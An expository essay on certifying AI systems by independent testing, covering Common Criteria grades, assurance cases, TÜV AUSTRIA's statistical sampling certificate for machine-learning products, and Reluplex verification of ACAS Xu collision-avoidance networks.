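# Certifying AI systems by independent testing instead of trust in their parts

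## What it means to certify a system without trusting its parts

Certification is a formal statement by a body other than the maker that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Laboratories have certified locks and other security products for more than a century. Systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to certify because developers train their central part, a learned model, on examples instead of designing it step by step, and nobody can yet explain in detail how the model works. A certifier therefore needs evidence that does not depend on understanding the model or trusting its maker's claims about it.

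High-security locks are a simple example. The American insurance industry set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894 because it feared fires from electric light bulbs, and in 1913 the laboratory, by then called Underwriters' Laboratories, began to approve security products. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, explains that an evaluator spends a fixed amount of effort looking for flaws and reports on them, and the laboratory then accepts the lock, rejects it or asks for changes. In 2000 the requirement might have been that the lock resist picking for ten minutes. The resulting certificate covers one model of lock, but not the door frame, against a burglar with picks. It rests on the evidence of an evaluator whose employer gets much of its income from testing fees. It is harder to say how long the certificate stays true. By 2010 bumping, which opens a lock with a specially cut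 key and a sharp tap, had become a serious threat that the old requirement didn't cover, and picks had improved as well. German laboratories have been willing to withdraw certificates as attacks improved, but American ones seem reluctant, which Anderson suggests may be because they fear lawsuits.

### Certificates for processes, products and people

*Assurance* means justifying, with evidence and argument, a claim about how a system will behave. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), the safety-critical software specialists Bloomfield and Rushby say the claim should be rational to believe and very likely to survive later experience. Such a claim might be that a certain harm occurs no more than once in a million demands on the system. *Evaluation* means gathering evidence for or against the claim, whether by testing the product or by reading its design.

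*Conformity assessment* checks whether a product meets requirements, and the maker may carry it out alone. A European toy manufacturer puts the CE mark on its own product, whereas a car typically has to pass tests at an independent laboratory first. Certification requires an outside body, so the mark on the toy is only the maker's declaration. An *audit* compares an organisation's records and practices with stated rules, and an auditor can complete one without examining a product.

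Certificates also cover different things. An ISO 9001 certificate covers a company's way of working, because this very common standard for quality management requires the company to document how it designs, tests and audits. The lock certificate covers a product, and an airline pilot's type rating covers a person who has trained on one type of aircraft. None of these can replace another, since a company with excellent paperwork can sell a bad lock and a qualified pilot can take off in a defective aircraft. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson (2008) granted that ISO 9001 at its best helps a firm trace faults to their source and stop them recurring, but he thought it very often came down to box-ticking. He also wanted development teams to lose their ratings once the people who had earned them left.

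### What a grade records

Product certificates often carry a grade, which buyers easily misread. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating IT security, define seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each level adds to what the evaluators examine.

| Level | What the evaluators examine | Attacker the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product, its user guidance and a specification of its functions and interfaces | None named; evaluators search for publicly known weaknesses |
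| EAL2 | Also a basic description of the architecture and the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Also the architectural design, fuller test coverage and controls on the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also a modular design and some of the implementation | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Also semi-formal descriptions of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Also a formal model of selected security policies | High |
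| EAL7 | Also formal representations of the design, with independent confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

The evaluators test only the security functions that the product claims to have, under the conditions that its documents assume, so the scale is not a measure of security, though the right-hand column makes it look like one. The claims are in a separate document, often a *protection profile*, which lists the requirements for a type of product. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) agreed on a mailing list that the EAL number concerns assurance, while the profile specifies what the product has to do.

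He was responding to Microsoft's announcement in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had been certified at EAL4. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reports that Microsoft promoted the certificate heavily. As METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* points out, the profile behind that grade assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. The evaluators had examined fairly thoroughly whether Windows could cope with careless colleagues, but not whether it could withstand a determined criminal on the internet.

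Anderson compared three profiles that all carry the grade EAL4+ (the plus marks extra requirements). A smartcard profile concentrated on keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks did not need the design. One for cash dispensers left out problems that were already well known at the time. The German government's profile for doctors' and nurses' identity cards carefully covered physical tampering, power analysis and misuse of functions. A buyer can learn very little from the grade without the profile, but if two products meet the same good profile, the one with the higher grade has more evidence behind it.

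Who pays for an evaluation also affects the evidence. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor pays the evaluating laboratory, so it can shop around for an easy one. In 2007 Anderson and colleagues found that certified terminals for entering card PINs were insecure. Visa refused to withdraw its certification, and the British government replied that nobody had registered the evaluation with it. By 2020 Anderson was calling one-off product evaluations moribund. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the current edition of the Common Criteria, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5* (2026), still lists assurance levels EAL1 to EAL7.

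### Safe components and safe systems

Even the strictest evaluation can fail if it leaves out part of the system. The American government evaluated the IBM 4758, a processor for cryptographic keys, to its highest standard of physical tamper-resistance, but attackers then broke it easily. Anderson explains that the evaluators had looked only at the hardware, while the attackers also looked at the software running on it.

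Here a component is one part, such as a chip, a sensor or a learned model, and the system is the whole as people use it, with its safeguards, operators and surroundings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only for its role in a particular function of a particular aircraft. The reason, according to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), is that the hazards all lie in the environment, so a mechanism's safety is meaningful only in relation to the environment where it will work.

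Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the point to language models in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, using phishing as their example. An email that urges an employee to open an attachment before a deadline reads like ordinary office mail. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Defences therefore have to be mainly outside the model. This argument is convincing for harms that depend on context, but weaker for outputs that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as working instructions for a biological weapon.

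A component failure occurs when a part stops meeting its requirements. A system failure, as Bloomfield and Rushby use the term, occurs when parts that all meet their requirements interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Safe components therefore do not guarantee a safe system, because engineers can check each part against its requirements without examining what the parts do together or whether the requirements were right.

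The Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved both a component failure and software that responded as its designers had intended. The flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS in normal flight, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby say the mistake was in the requirements, because the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. They say that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify software against its safety requirements, and that the faults were in the requirements and the analysis behind them. Outside checking had also decreased. Anderson reports that the FAA had let Boeing's engineers take over much of the safety evaluation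 that its own staff used to do.

Drawing the system's boundary too narrowly hides such problems, and AI makes this mistake easier because it quietly takes over work that people used to do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who ran a hazard analysis on a machine-learning tool for monitoring prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, they found previously unrecognised hazards in the surrounding human organisation.

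Conversely, a system can be safe even if one of its components is unreliable, as long as the component's errors don't reach the outside world. Engineers can add a guard, a separate and usually simpler part that checks the component's behaviour during operation and intervenes when a check fails. They can also design the system to fail safely, as when a faulty train comes to a halt. Both remedies add risks of their own. A fire-suppression system, for example, reduces the danger of fire but can itself fail, so engineers have to redo the analysis with the added part included. A second component that does the same job by a different method also helps, but engineers cannot simply assume that the two will fail on different occasions.

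### Checking the model from outside or assuring it from within

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to deal with an AI component. Under the *dependability perspective*, engineers rely little or not at all on the component behaving well and put conventionally engineered checks around it. Under the *trustworthiness perspective*, they try to assure the component itself through careful training, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), internal restrictions and automated examination. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe this as the difference between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI".

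The case for checking a system from outside starts from the limits of testing. If testers initially treat every failure rate as equally likely, and the system then runs for *n* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *m* hours without failing is *n*/(*n* + *m*). The chance of it running for another *n* hours without failing is therefore one half. Civil aviation requires a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that supporting this by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running in parallel.

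Aircraft meet the target because engineers also know how the design works. If they are 95% confident beforehand that the system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure justify a prediction of roughly 10*n* more. Ten thousand hours of failure-free testing are then enough to justify the first hundred thousand hours of service, and failure-free service in turn justifies a longer prediction. This inference assumes that the system and its environment stay the same, so a software update or a change in operating conditions can invalidate it. Engineers can't take even the first step for a learned model, because nobody understands its workings well enough to claim 95% confidence that it has no faults.

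A small formula shows why the perspectives are ends of a spectrum. For a component with a guard around it, the chance of an accident on any one demand is

*P*(accident) = *P*(component fails dangerously) × *P*(guard misses the failure).

A pure dependability argument assumes that the component may fail every time and relies entirely on the guard to catch the failures. A pure trustworthiness argument gives no credit for a guard and relies entirely on the component. Most real designs rely partly on each. If the component fails once in a hundred demands and the guard misses one in a thousand of those failures, the system fails once in a hundred thousand demands. Making either part ten times more reliable would cut the system's failure rate tenfold, provided the other part's rate stayed the same. In practice, the failures that remain after the component improves may also be hard for the guard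 to catch, in which case the guard misses a larger share of them.

Many systems also cannot reach the dependability end. A guard on a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept guards that contain some AI, provided that simpler or differently built parts guard them in turn, down to a layer that engineers can assure by conventional means.

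Bloomfield and Rushby write from near the dependability end and invite others to argue for the opposite end, but their own work supplies much of the material for that argument. A guard needs a rule to check against, and they admit that for open-ended office work or research by a language model, correctness is hard to specify and check. The supplier of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it, so it can improve the model but cannot analyse the hazards of each application. And where the guard is itself a learned model, somebody has to assure that model from within, at least in part.

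They counter that training suppresses a model's faults imperfectly, because there are huge numbers of defects, each of them rare, and that "aligning" an opaque model with human intentions is an intractable problem. The rare defects are a strong reason to want an outside check wherever one is possible. But their argument doesn't show that alignment is intractable. That is the judgement of experienced engineers in a two-page position paper, which doesn't measure how far training can reduce faults.

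### Assurance cases and trusted parts

Wherever a design sits on the spectrum, somebody has to write down why the available evidence supports the safety claim. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument that links a top claim about a system to subclaims and evidence. For the lock it could be as short as this:

- **Claim:** A burglar needs at least ten minutes to open this lock.
- **Argument:** Burglars open such locks by picking, the evaluator picks at least as well as they do, and the locks in the shops match the sample.
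- **Evidence:** In twenty attempts the evaluator never opened the sample in under ten minutes.

Bumping invalidates the argument even though the evidence still holds, because burglars can open the lock without picking it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of doubt a *defeater*. In their method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers can raise a defeater against any claim or step, and the case's writers must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect the subclaims under each step to entail the claim above it, so that gaps in the reasoning are visible. Real cases have many layers, and their writers usually want them to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers.

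The argument about the lock also depends on things that the twenty attempts did not test, such as the evaluator's honesty and the factory's consistency. These are trusted parts. A part is trusted if its failure or dishonesty would make the safety claim false, whether or not it deserves trust. The idea comes from computer security, where the *trusted computing base* is the hardware and software on which a computer's security depends. The rest of the system is much larger and can misbehave without breaking that security. Rushby defined the trusted computing base in 1981 as the core of the operating system plus the programs allowed to override its access rules. Security engineers try to keep this base small because they can examine a small body of code far more thoroughly than a large one.

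A certificate can omit a part that users must trust. Several European governments passed laws that made businesses recognise digital signatures from smartcards, and vendors had protection profiles written for the card as a secure signing device. But citizens read the document on a personal computer, where malicious software can show them one text and send another to the card. The certified card would produce a valid signature on whatever it received. Anderson reports that the profiles excluded the computer because the problem was too hard. A guard around a learned model needs the same scrutiny. It can remove the need to trust the model, but users must then trust the guard, the sensors that feed it and the people who wrote its rules.

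## TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate: testing a machine-learning product on random samples

For many learned models, nobody can write the rule that a guard would need. For example, no short rule separates chest X-rays that show pneumonia from those that don't. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, sells a certificate for such products. The certificate is based on testing the product on random cases from the conditions where it will be used and counting its errors.

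### The certificate and the people behind it

TÜV AUSTRIA developed the scheme with the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, a research centre in Upper Austria. The work began in 2019, according to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025). The white paper *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) introduced the first *audit catalogue*, the list of requirements that auditors check. It limited the catalogue to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers.

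By October 2023 the catalogue had grown to about 300 requirements, according to TÜV AUSTRIA's slides, *Trusted AI* (2023). The requirements cover secure software development, how the model works, and ethics and data protection. Auditors review documents, interview the developers and then test the model. If the product passes, they return each year for a monitoring audit, and the product must be recertified after three years. The slides also grade applications by the harm they could do. An X-ray classifier for pneumonia would belong in level 3, the highest the scheme permits, because a missed case can kill. TÜV AUSTRIA was then still working on its criteria for high-risk systems.

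The second edition of the catalogue appeared in September 2025. TÜV AUSTRIA's product page, *Solution*, still limits the certificate to supervised learning. Schweighofer and colleagues report that the scheme is not accredited, meaning no official body has confirmed the certifier's competence to run it, and that it does not count as an assessment under the EU AI Act. Work on the scheme continues, and Johannes Kepler University Linz's *Zertifizierung von Deep Learning (TÜV III)* lists contract research with TÜV AUSTRIA's holding company until February 2027.

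Land Oberösterreich's *Österreichs erstes KI-Zertifizierungszentrum startet in OÖ* (2023), a press document from the government of Upper Austria, mentions a series of pilot projects but names no customer or product. Schweighofer and colleagues published a list of typical mistakes found in the audits. Some developers had tested a product only on data from German-speaking countries although they meant to sell it across Europe. Others had put images from one video into both the training data and the test data, or had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them. In one health-care audit, the training images showed only light skin. The audits evidently find problems that a maker's own accuracy figure could easily have hidden, but the list doesn't show whether certified products go on to fail less often than others.

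Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) make the main argument for the method in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, and all three have a stake in it. Doms runs AI services at TÜV AUSTRIA, Nessler managed certification research at the Hagenberg centre, and Hochreiter heads the university institute. In 2023 TÜV AUSTRIA and the Hagenberg centre also founded a joint company, TRUSTIFAI, which offers consulting and preliminary audits as well as certification. pressetext's *Reliable AI development starts with TÜV AUSTRIA* quotes a managing director: "Our services guarantee success." A certifier that advises a client from the planning stage and later judges the result has a motive to find that its advice worked. This hardly affects the argument for the method, because anyone can check the statistics. It matters more for individual certificates, because the full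 catalogue was not public when *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reviewed the scheme, and other auditors could not use it directly.

### Defining a domain precise enough to sample from

Nessler and colleagues want products to have *functional trustworthiness*. A product has it if its makers have defined the application domain precisely, derived the minimum performance from the risks, and shown in a valid statistical test that the product meets it in that domain. Suppose a company wants a certificate for software that decides whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia.

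"Detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays" is only an intended purpose, and nobody can draw a random sample from a purpose. Schweighofer and colleagues require a description of the conditions of use, the technical requirements for the input, and a recipe for drawing samples. For the X-ray software, these could be:

- **Use:** adults who arrive with a cough or fever at the emergency departments of twenty named hospitals.
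- **Input:** frontal images from listed machines, at a stated resolution, with the patient in a stated position.
- **Sampling:** list every eligible patient over the next three months, choose from the list with a random-number generator, and take one image per patient.

The sampling recipe specifies more than an operational design domain, which states the conditions under which a system is meant to work but not how often each occurs. A failure rate can't be interpreted without those frequencies. Schweighofer and colleagues show why with a detector for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. A detector that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one would score 80% on a simple random sample and 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, so a buyer whose factory makes mostly red parts needs to know which sampling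 recipe the testers used.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also bases the test sample on the operational design domain and recommends random sampling where engineers need statistical confidence. If the domain is mixed, they can divide it into groups and sample at random within each.

### Deriving the minimum performance from the risks

In ordinary engineering, a risk analysis takes the likelihood of each fault as given. For learned models, Nessler and colleagues instead start from the harm people are prepared to accept and work back to the highest failure rate the model may have. That rate becomes the requirement.

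Suppose the twenty hospitals see 10,000 pneumonia patients a year and will accept at most ten whom both the software and a doctor overlook. If the doctor also looks at each image and catches nine in ten of the software's misses, the software may miss 100 patients, or 1%. It would need a separate limit for false alarms, and limits for groups of patients if the company claims that it works equally well for all of them.

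The 1% depends heavily on the doctor. Nessler and colleagues observe that users of such assistants usually start out mistrustful and later become overconfident. If doctors come to catch only half of the software's misses, fifty patients a year go undiagnosed, even though the software still meets its requirement. The certificate therefore relies on trust in both the doctors and whoever writes the risk analysis.

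### How many tests the claim needs

Let *p* be the probability that the software misses a pneumonia case drawn at random from the domain. If the cases are independent, the probability that it gets through *n* of them without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a clean run to be unlikely for software that is not good enough, so they choose a small number α, usually 5%, and require

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

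For *p* = 1% and α = 5%, the result is 298.07, so the software has to get 299 cases right in a row. For *p* = 0.01% and the same α, it has to get 29,956 right. At α = 5%, the required number is about 3/*p*.

If the software misses one case, the testers have to allow for both possible outcomes, no miss and one miss. The condition becomes

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α,

and the number of cases for the 1% claim rises from 299 to 473.

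| Highest failure probability claimed, at 95% confidence | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true miss rate were 1% or worse, the software would get through 299 random samples without a miss at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the product has a 95% chance of being good enough. The claim also concerns the average over the domain, so the software may still fail on nearly every patient of some rare kind.

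Testers also have to set the test plan beforehand. If they run 299 cases and decide to continue to 473 only after seeing one miss, software with a 1% miss rate has a 7.6% chance of passing at either 299 or 473 cases, instead of 5%.

Good products can also fail the clean-run test. Software that misses one case in 200, half the allowed rate, gets through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. A company that expects an occasional failure will do better with a larger sample and a permitted number of misses. Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a required accuracy of 90%. A model that gets 94 of 100 cases right does not pass, because a model with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least that well about 12% of the time. A model that gets 188 of 200 right has the same measured accuracy but passes, because that probability drops to about 3%.

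Testing takes more work when the condition is rare. If one eligible patient in ten has pneumonia, the testers need about 3,000 patients to find 299 cases, and somebody has to diagnose them all. Nessler and colleagues accept that many applications will inevitably require a big effort. Such a test is infeasible for the failure rates that aviation requires.

### Fixed test sets and "representative" training data

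Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the sample after training has finished. It would be much cheaper to assemble one good set of X-rays and test every product on it, as researchers routinely do with benchmark datasets. But they argue that a benchmark serves to compare training methods under equal conditions, whereas a certifier wants to know how one particular model will perform in the real world. Once a certificate with commercial value depends on a fixed set, nobody can rule out that information from it will influence training. This can happen through copied images or through engineers who remember which cases went wrong last time.

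This can easily happen by accident, as it did with a well-known pneumonia detector. Its developers used 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients and split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. Many patients had several images, so the same people appeared in both sets, and as Schweighofer and colleagues recount, the model memorised features of individual patients. Later versions kept all of a patient's images in the same set, and the measured performance fell. Even when the test data are sampled after training, a patient from the training data can return to the hospital. The recipe for the X-ray software should exclude these returning patients if the company wants to make a claim about new ones.

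The argument is strong against test sets that are public or reused, but weaker against a set that the certifier draws at random, keeps secret and uses once, because such a set satisfies the formula just as well. Even a secret set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each verdict gives the developer a little information about its contents.

In the draft EU AI Act, regulators also tried to secure quality by requiring that training data represent the people on whom a system will be used. Nessler and colleagues object that nobody can ensure that each training example has an equal effect on the finished model. Some training methods give certain examples more weight, and developers often add unusual or artificial ones to make the model perform better. Balanced training data therefore does not guarantee a fair model. To find out whether the X-ray software works as well for women as for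 men, testers should sample women and men and count the misses in each group.

This is right about what counts as proof, but TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors were also right to treat the training set with only light skin as a serious finding. A gap in the training data gives testers good reason to expect failures in the missing group and to take more samples from it.

Access to the model and its data is useful for the same reason. It gives auditors a chance to discover leaks between training and test data, which would make the count of misses worthless. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* went further and called certification impossible without access to the model's internal states, because an auditor would otherwise have to try every possible input. That would be true of a guarantee covering every input, but the statistical test of the 1% claim needs only inputs, outputs and correct diagnoses, so it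 could be run without seeing inside the model. Schweighofer and colleagues themselves call it an illusion that performance tests alone could settle the quality of an AI system.

### Errors in the domain and in the diagnoses

Even a perfect test proves little if it covers the wrong domain. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) notes that specifying the permitted range of inputs is often not trivial, and the company that writes the definition also has an interest in leaving out the hard cases. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that a description in words will never be exact, so they borrow the legal idea of the "average informed user" and define the true domain as what reasonably informed readers, taken together, would understand the description to mean. A court could work with that standard, but a tester could not use it to decide whether an X-ray of a patient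 lying slightly crooked belongs in the sample. If many images are doubtful in this way, different testers will arrive at different failure rates.

Random sampling can also miss rare but important cases. If one patient in a thousand has an implant that causes the software to make errors, a sample of 299 contains no such patient 74% of the time. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a rival catalogue, asks developers to measure how completely their data covers the domain, for instance by dividing the range of inputs into a grid and checking that no cell is empty. It concedes that this check can never be conclusive in open-ended settings and that developers need a strategy for new situations, such as logging them.

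Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions, provided they then weight the results by each region's share of the domain. Suppose a tenth of the images come from portable machines and the rest from fixed ones. The testers take 500 images from each group and find 20 misses in the portable group and 5 in the fixed group. The raw miss rate is 2.5%, but the rate for the domain is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3%. The testers also learn that the software does badly on images from portable machines. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 would have shown this much less clearly, because it would contain only about 100 such images.

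Synthetic cases are the other way to save effort, and Nessler and colleagues permit them in part and under certain circumstances. They want a precise mathematical argument for each application, and they warn that simulated data usually differs at least slightly from reality. Testers can use an artificial X-ray to show that the software fails on a certain kind of image, but to count it as one of the 299, they need evidence from real images that the software would treat a real one the same way.

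The formula also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) makes this explicit by defining reliability only relative to a distribution of queries and a function that scores each answer as right or wrong. For the X-ray software, the score depends on a doctor's diagnosis, which can be wrong. If doctors overlook half of the cases that the software overlooks, a clean run of 299 supports a miss rate of 2% instead of 1%. If they wrongly mark one in a hundred correct answers as a miss, the company suffers, because even perfect software has only a 5% chance of a clean run. The diagnoses therefore have to be much more accurate than the software is supposed to be. A panel of specialists with follow-up tests may achieve that for a 1% claim, but it is hard to see who could for 0.01%. TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue requires developers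 to document how they label their data, which helps auditors find careless labelling but does not correct errors that competent doctors share.

### When conditions or the model change

A certificate based on random samples applies to the conditions from which the samples came. Hospitals buy new machines and new diseases appear. Ideally the company would keep measuring the software's accuracy, but this takes a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest watching the inputs instead, and they give a bound:

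|error after the change − error before it| ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of inputs between the old and the new conditions. If a new type of machine starts producing 5% of the images and nothing else changes, *d* is at most 0.05, so an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 6%.

The bound assumes that the right answer for any image stays the same. If doctors change their definition of pneumonia, or if a new disease looks like it on an X-ray, the software may make more errors while the images hardly change, so monitoring the inputs won't reveal the problem. Not every change in the inputs does harm, so Schweighofer and colleagues recommend checking the software on fresh, labelled cases whenever the monitoring detects one. With only a yearly audit, an increase in errors could go unnoticed for months.

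If performance has fallen, the company will want to retrain the model, but the old test doesn't apply to the retrained model. If each new version is tested at the 5% significance level, a company that submits ten inadequate versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose two remedies. In *fixed sequence testing*, each version gets the full 5%, but the first failure ends the series. The *fallback procedure* divides the 5% among the planned versions and continues after a failure. When a version passes, its share is added to the next version's. With two versions at 2.5% each, the first needs 368 clean cases for the 1% claim instead of 299. The second needs 299 if the first passed and 368 if it failed. Both procedures assume that the certifier knows about every attempt, so a company can defeat them by secretly testing its versions elsewhere. Nessler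 and colleagues say that no test in advance can establish how a model that keeps learning in use will behave.

### General-purpose models

A chatbot has no patients or machines to define its domain, and its users can type whatever they like. Nessler and colleagues propose restricting the claim to "typical first prompts". Testers could sample the questions people usually ask at the start of a conversation and measure how often the answers are factually correct. They think this could be a basis for certification, and I agree that it could work for a narrow claim. For example, a company that uses a language model only to answer questions about train timetables could define that domain, sample from its customers' questions and apply the same formula.

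The proposal covers little of what people do with these systems. After the first answer, users rephrase, add information and press for what they want, and some seek answers the provider has tried to block. Nessler and colleagues treat such a user as an attacker, whatever the user's intentions, and concede that a miss rate from randomly sampled prompts does not predict how well the model withstands a deliberate search. If one prompt in ten million produces a dangerous answer, a test of 29,956 random prompts will almost certainly not include one, but a determined user needs to find only one and can then share it. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the assessment of foundation models, the large general models underlying such products, to future work unless the model has a specific intended use.

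## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

Counting errors on random cases can show that X-ray software misses fewer than one patient in a hundred. An aircraft system whose failure could cause a crash must be far more reliable. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure during the combined working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a target of roughly one failure in 10⁹ flight hours. Testing alone cannot come close to showing that a system meets this target, so engineers also analyse the design. Researchers have tried to do the same for a neural network in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

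### How design analysis reduces the testing

Before testing an ordinary aircraft system, engineers review its requirements, design and code, and judge how likely it is to be free of faults. Suppose they are 95% confident that it is. They don't know how often the system would fail if it did contain a fault, so in *conservative Bayesian inference* they assume the failure rate that gives the worst prediction.

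Let *x* be the probability that a faulty system would get through *n* hours of testing. If its failure rate is constant and the system has passed the test, the probability of another *m* hours without a failure is

(0.95 + 0.05*x*ᵏ) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*), where *k* = 1 + *m*/*n*.

The worst case is a system of intermediate reliability, because a very unreliable one would probably have failed the test and a very reliable one would probably survive the later hours too. For *m* = 10*n*, the worst value of *x* is about 0.78, which gives a probability of 96.4%.

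| Further hours without a failure | With no prior knowledge | With 95% confidence that there are no faults |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 50% | At least 98.7% |
| 10*n* | 9% | At least 96.4% |
| Any number | Approaches 0% | At least 95% |

This is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that *n* good hours make another 10*n* likely. The test only raises confidence from 95% to 96.4%, so most of the confidence comes from the design analysis. If the engineers had no good reason for their 95%, a test of this length would not make up for it.

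The formula also assumes that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the counterintuitive result that an assessor who allows for correlation and wants to stay conservative must eventually lose confidence as the run of successes grows. A plausible reason is that when results come in streaks, even a mediocre system can have a long run of successes. The theory is still developing, and Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case predictions for whole collections of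 possible prior beliefs.

### Extending the claim year by year

A new aircraft can enter service before there is confidence in a billion hours, because only a few will fly in the first year. A modest test is enough to begin with, and each year without a failure then supports a claim about the next year and a larger fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby call this *bootstrapping*. If each step extends the claim tenfold, five steps lead from 10⁴ hours of testing to 10⁹.

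Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, and say he accepts the method when engineers start with justified confidence in the design. They also accept his point that early passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones. They consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start and experience only reduces the estimate further.

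That answer is reasonable if the initial confidence is sound, but early passengers bear the risk that it isn't, as they did on the 737 MAX. Bootstrapping therefore also needs a way to respond to problems that appear in service. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

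### From lookup tables to neural networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is its planned successor, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives horizontal advisories, which are either clear of conflict or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

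The designers worked out the advisories in advance. They modelled an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action changes the probabilities of what happens next, and computed a score for every advisory in a large number of situations. The aircraft then needs only to look up the scores for its current situation. Seven numbers describe that situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the angle at which it appears and the direction in which it is heading,
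- the speeds of both aircraft,
- the time until they lose their vertical separation,
- the previous advisory.

The resulting table is too large for onboard computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. Designers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

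Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Together they need less than 3 MB. Each network takes the other five numbers as input and has 300 hidden nodes in six layers. Developers had already checked the ACAS Xu system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept any distance or angle, including values between those in the table, so no finite number of simulations can rule out a wrong advisory.

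### How Reluplex checks every input in a region

Reluplex is a program that can check whether a neural network has a given property for infinitely many inputs at once. Katz and colleagues gave it a network and the opposite of the property they wanted, for example, "an aircraft is directly ahead and the network's advisory is clear of conflict". If Reluplex proves that no input meets these conditions, the property holds for every input in the region being checked. If it finds one that does, engineers can examine it as a counterexample.

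The difficulty comes from the hidden nodes. Each node adds up the values from the previous layer, multiplied by fixed weights. It passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, a rule called a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU). If somebody knew which nodes were on and which were off, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could solve them. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

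1. It represents each node by two variables, one for the sum and one for the output, and at first ignores the rule that connects them.
2. It uses the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
3. It picks a node whose output doesn't match its sum, corrects one of the two variables, and repairs any equations that the correction has upset.
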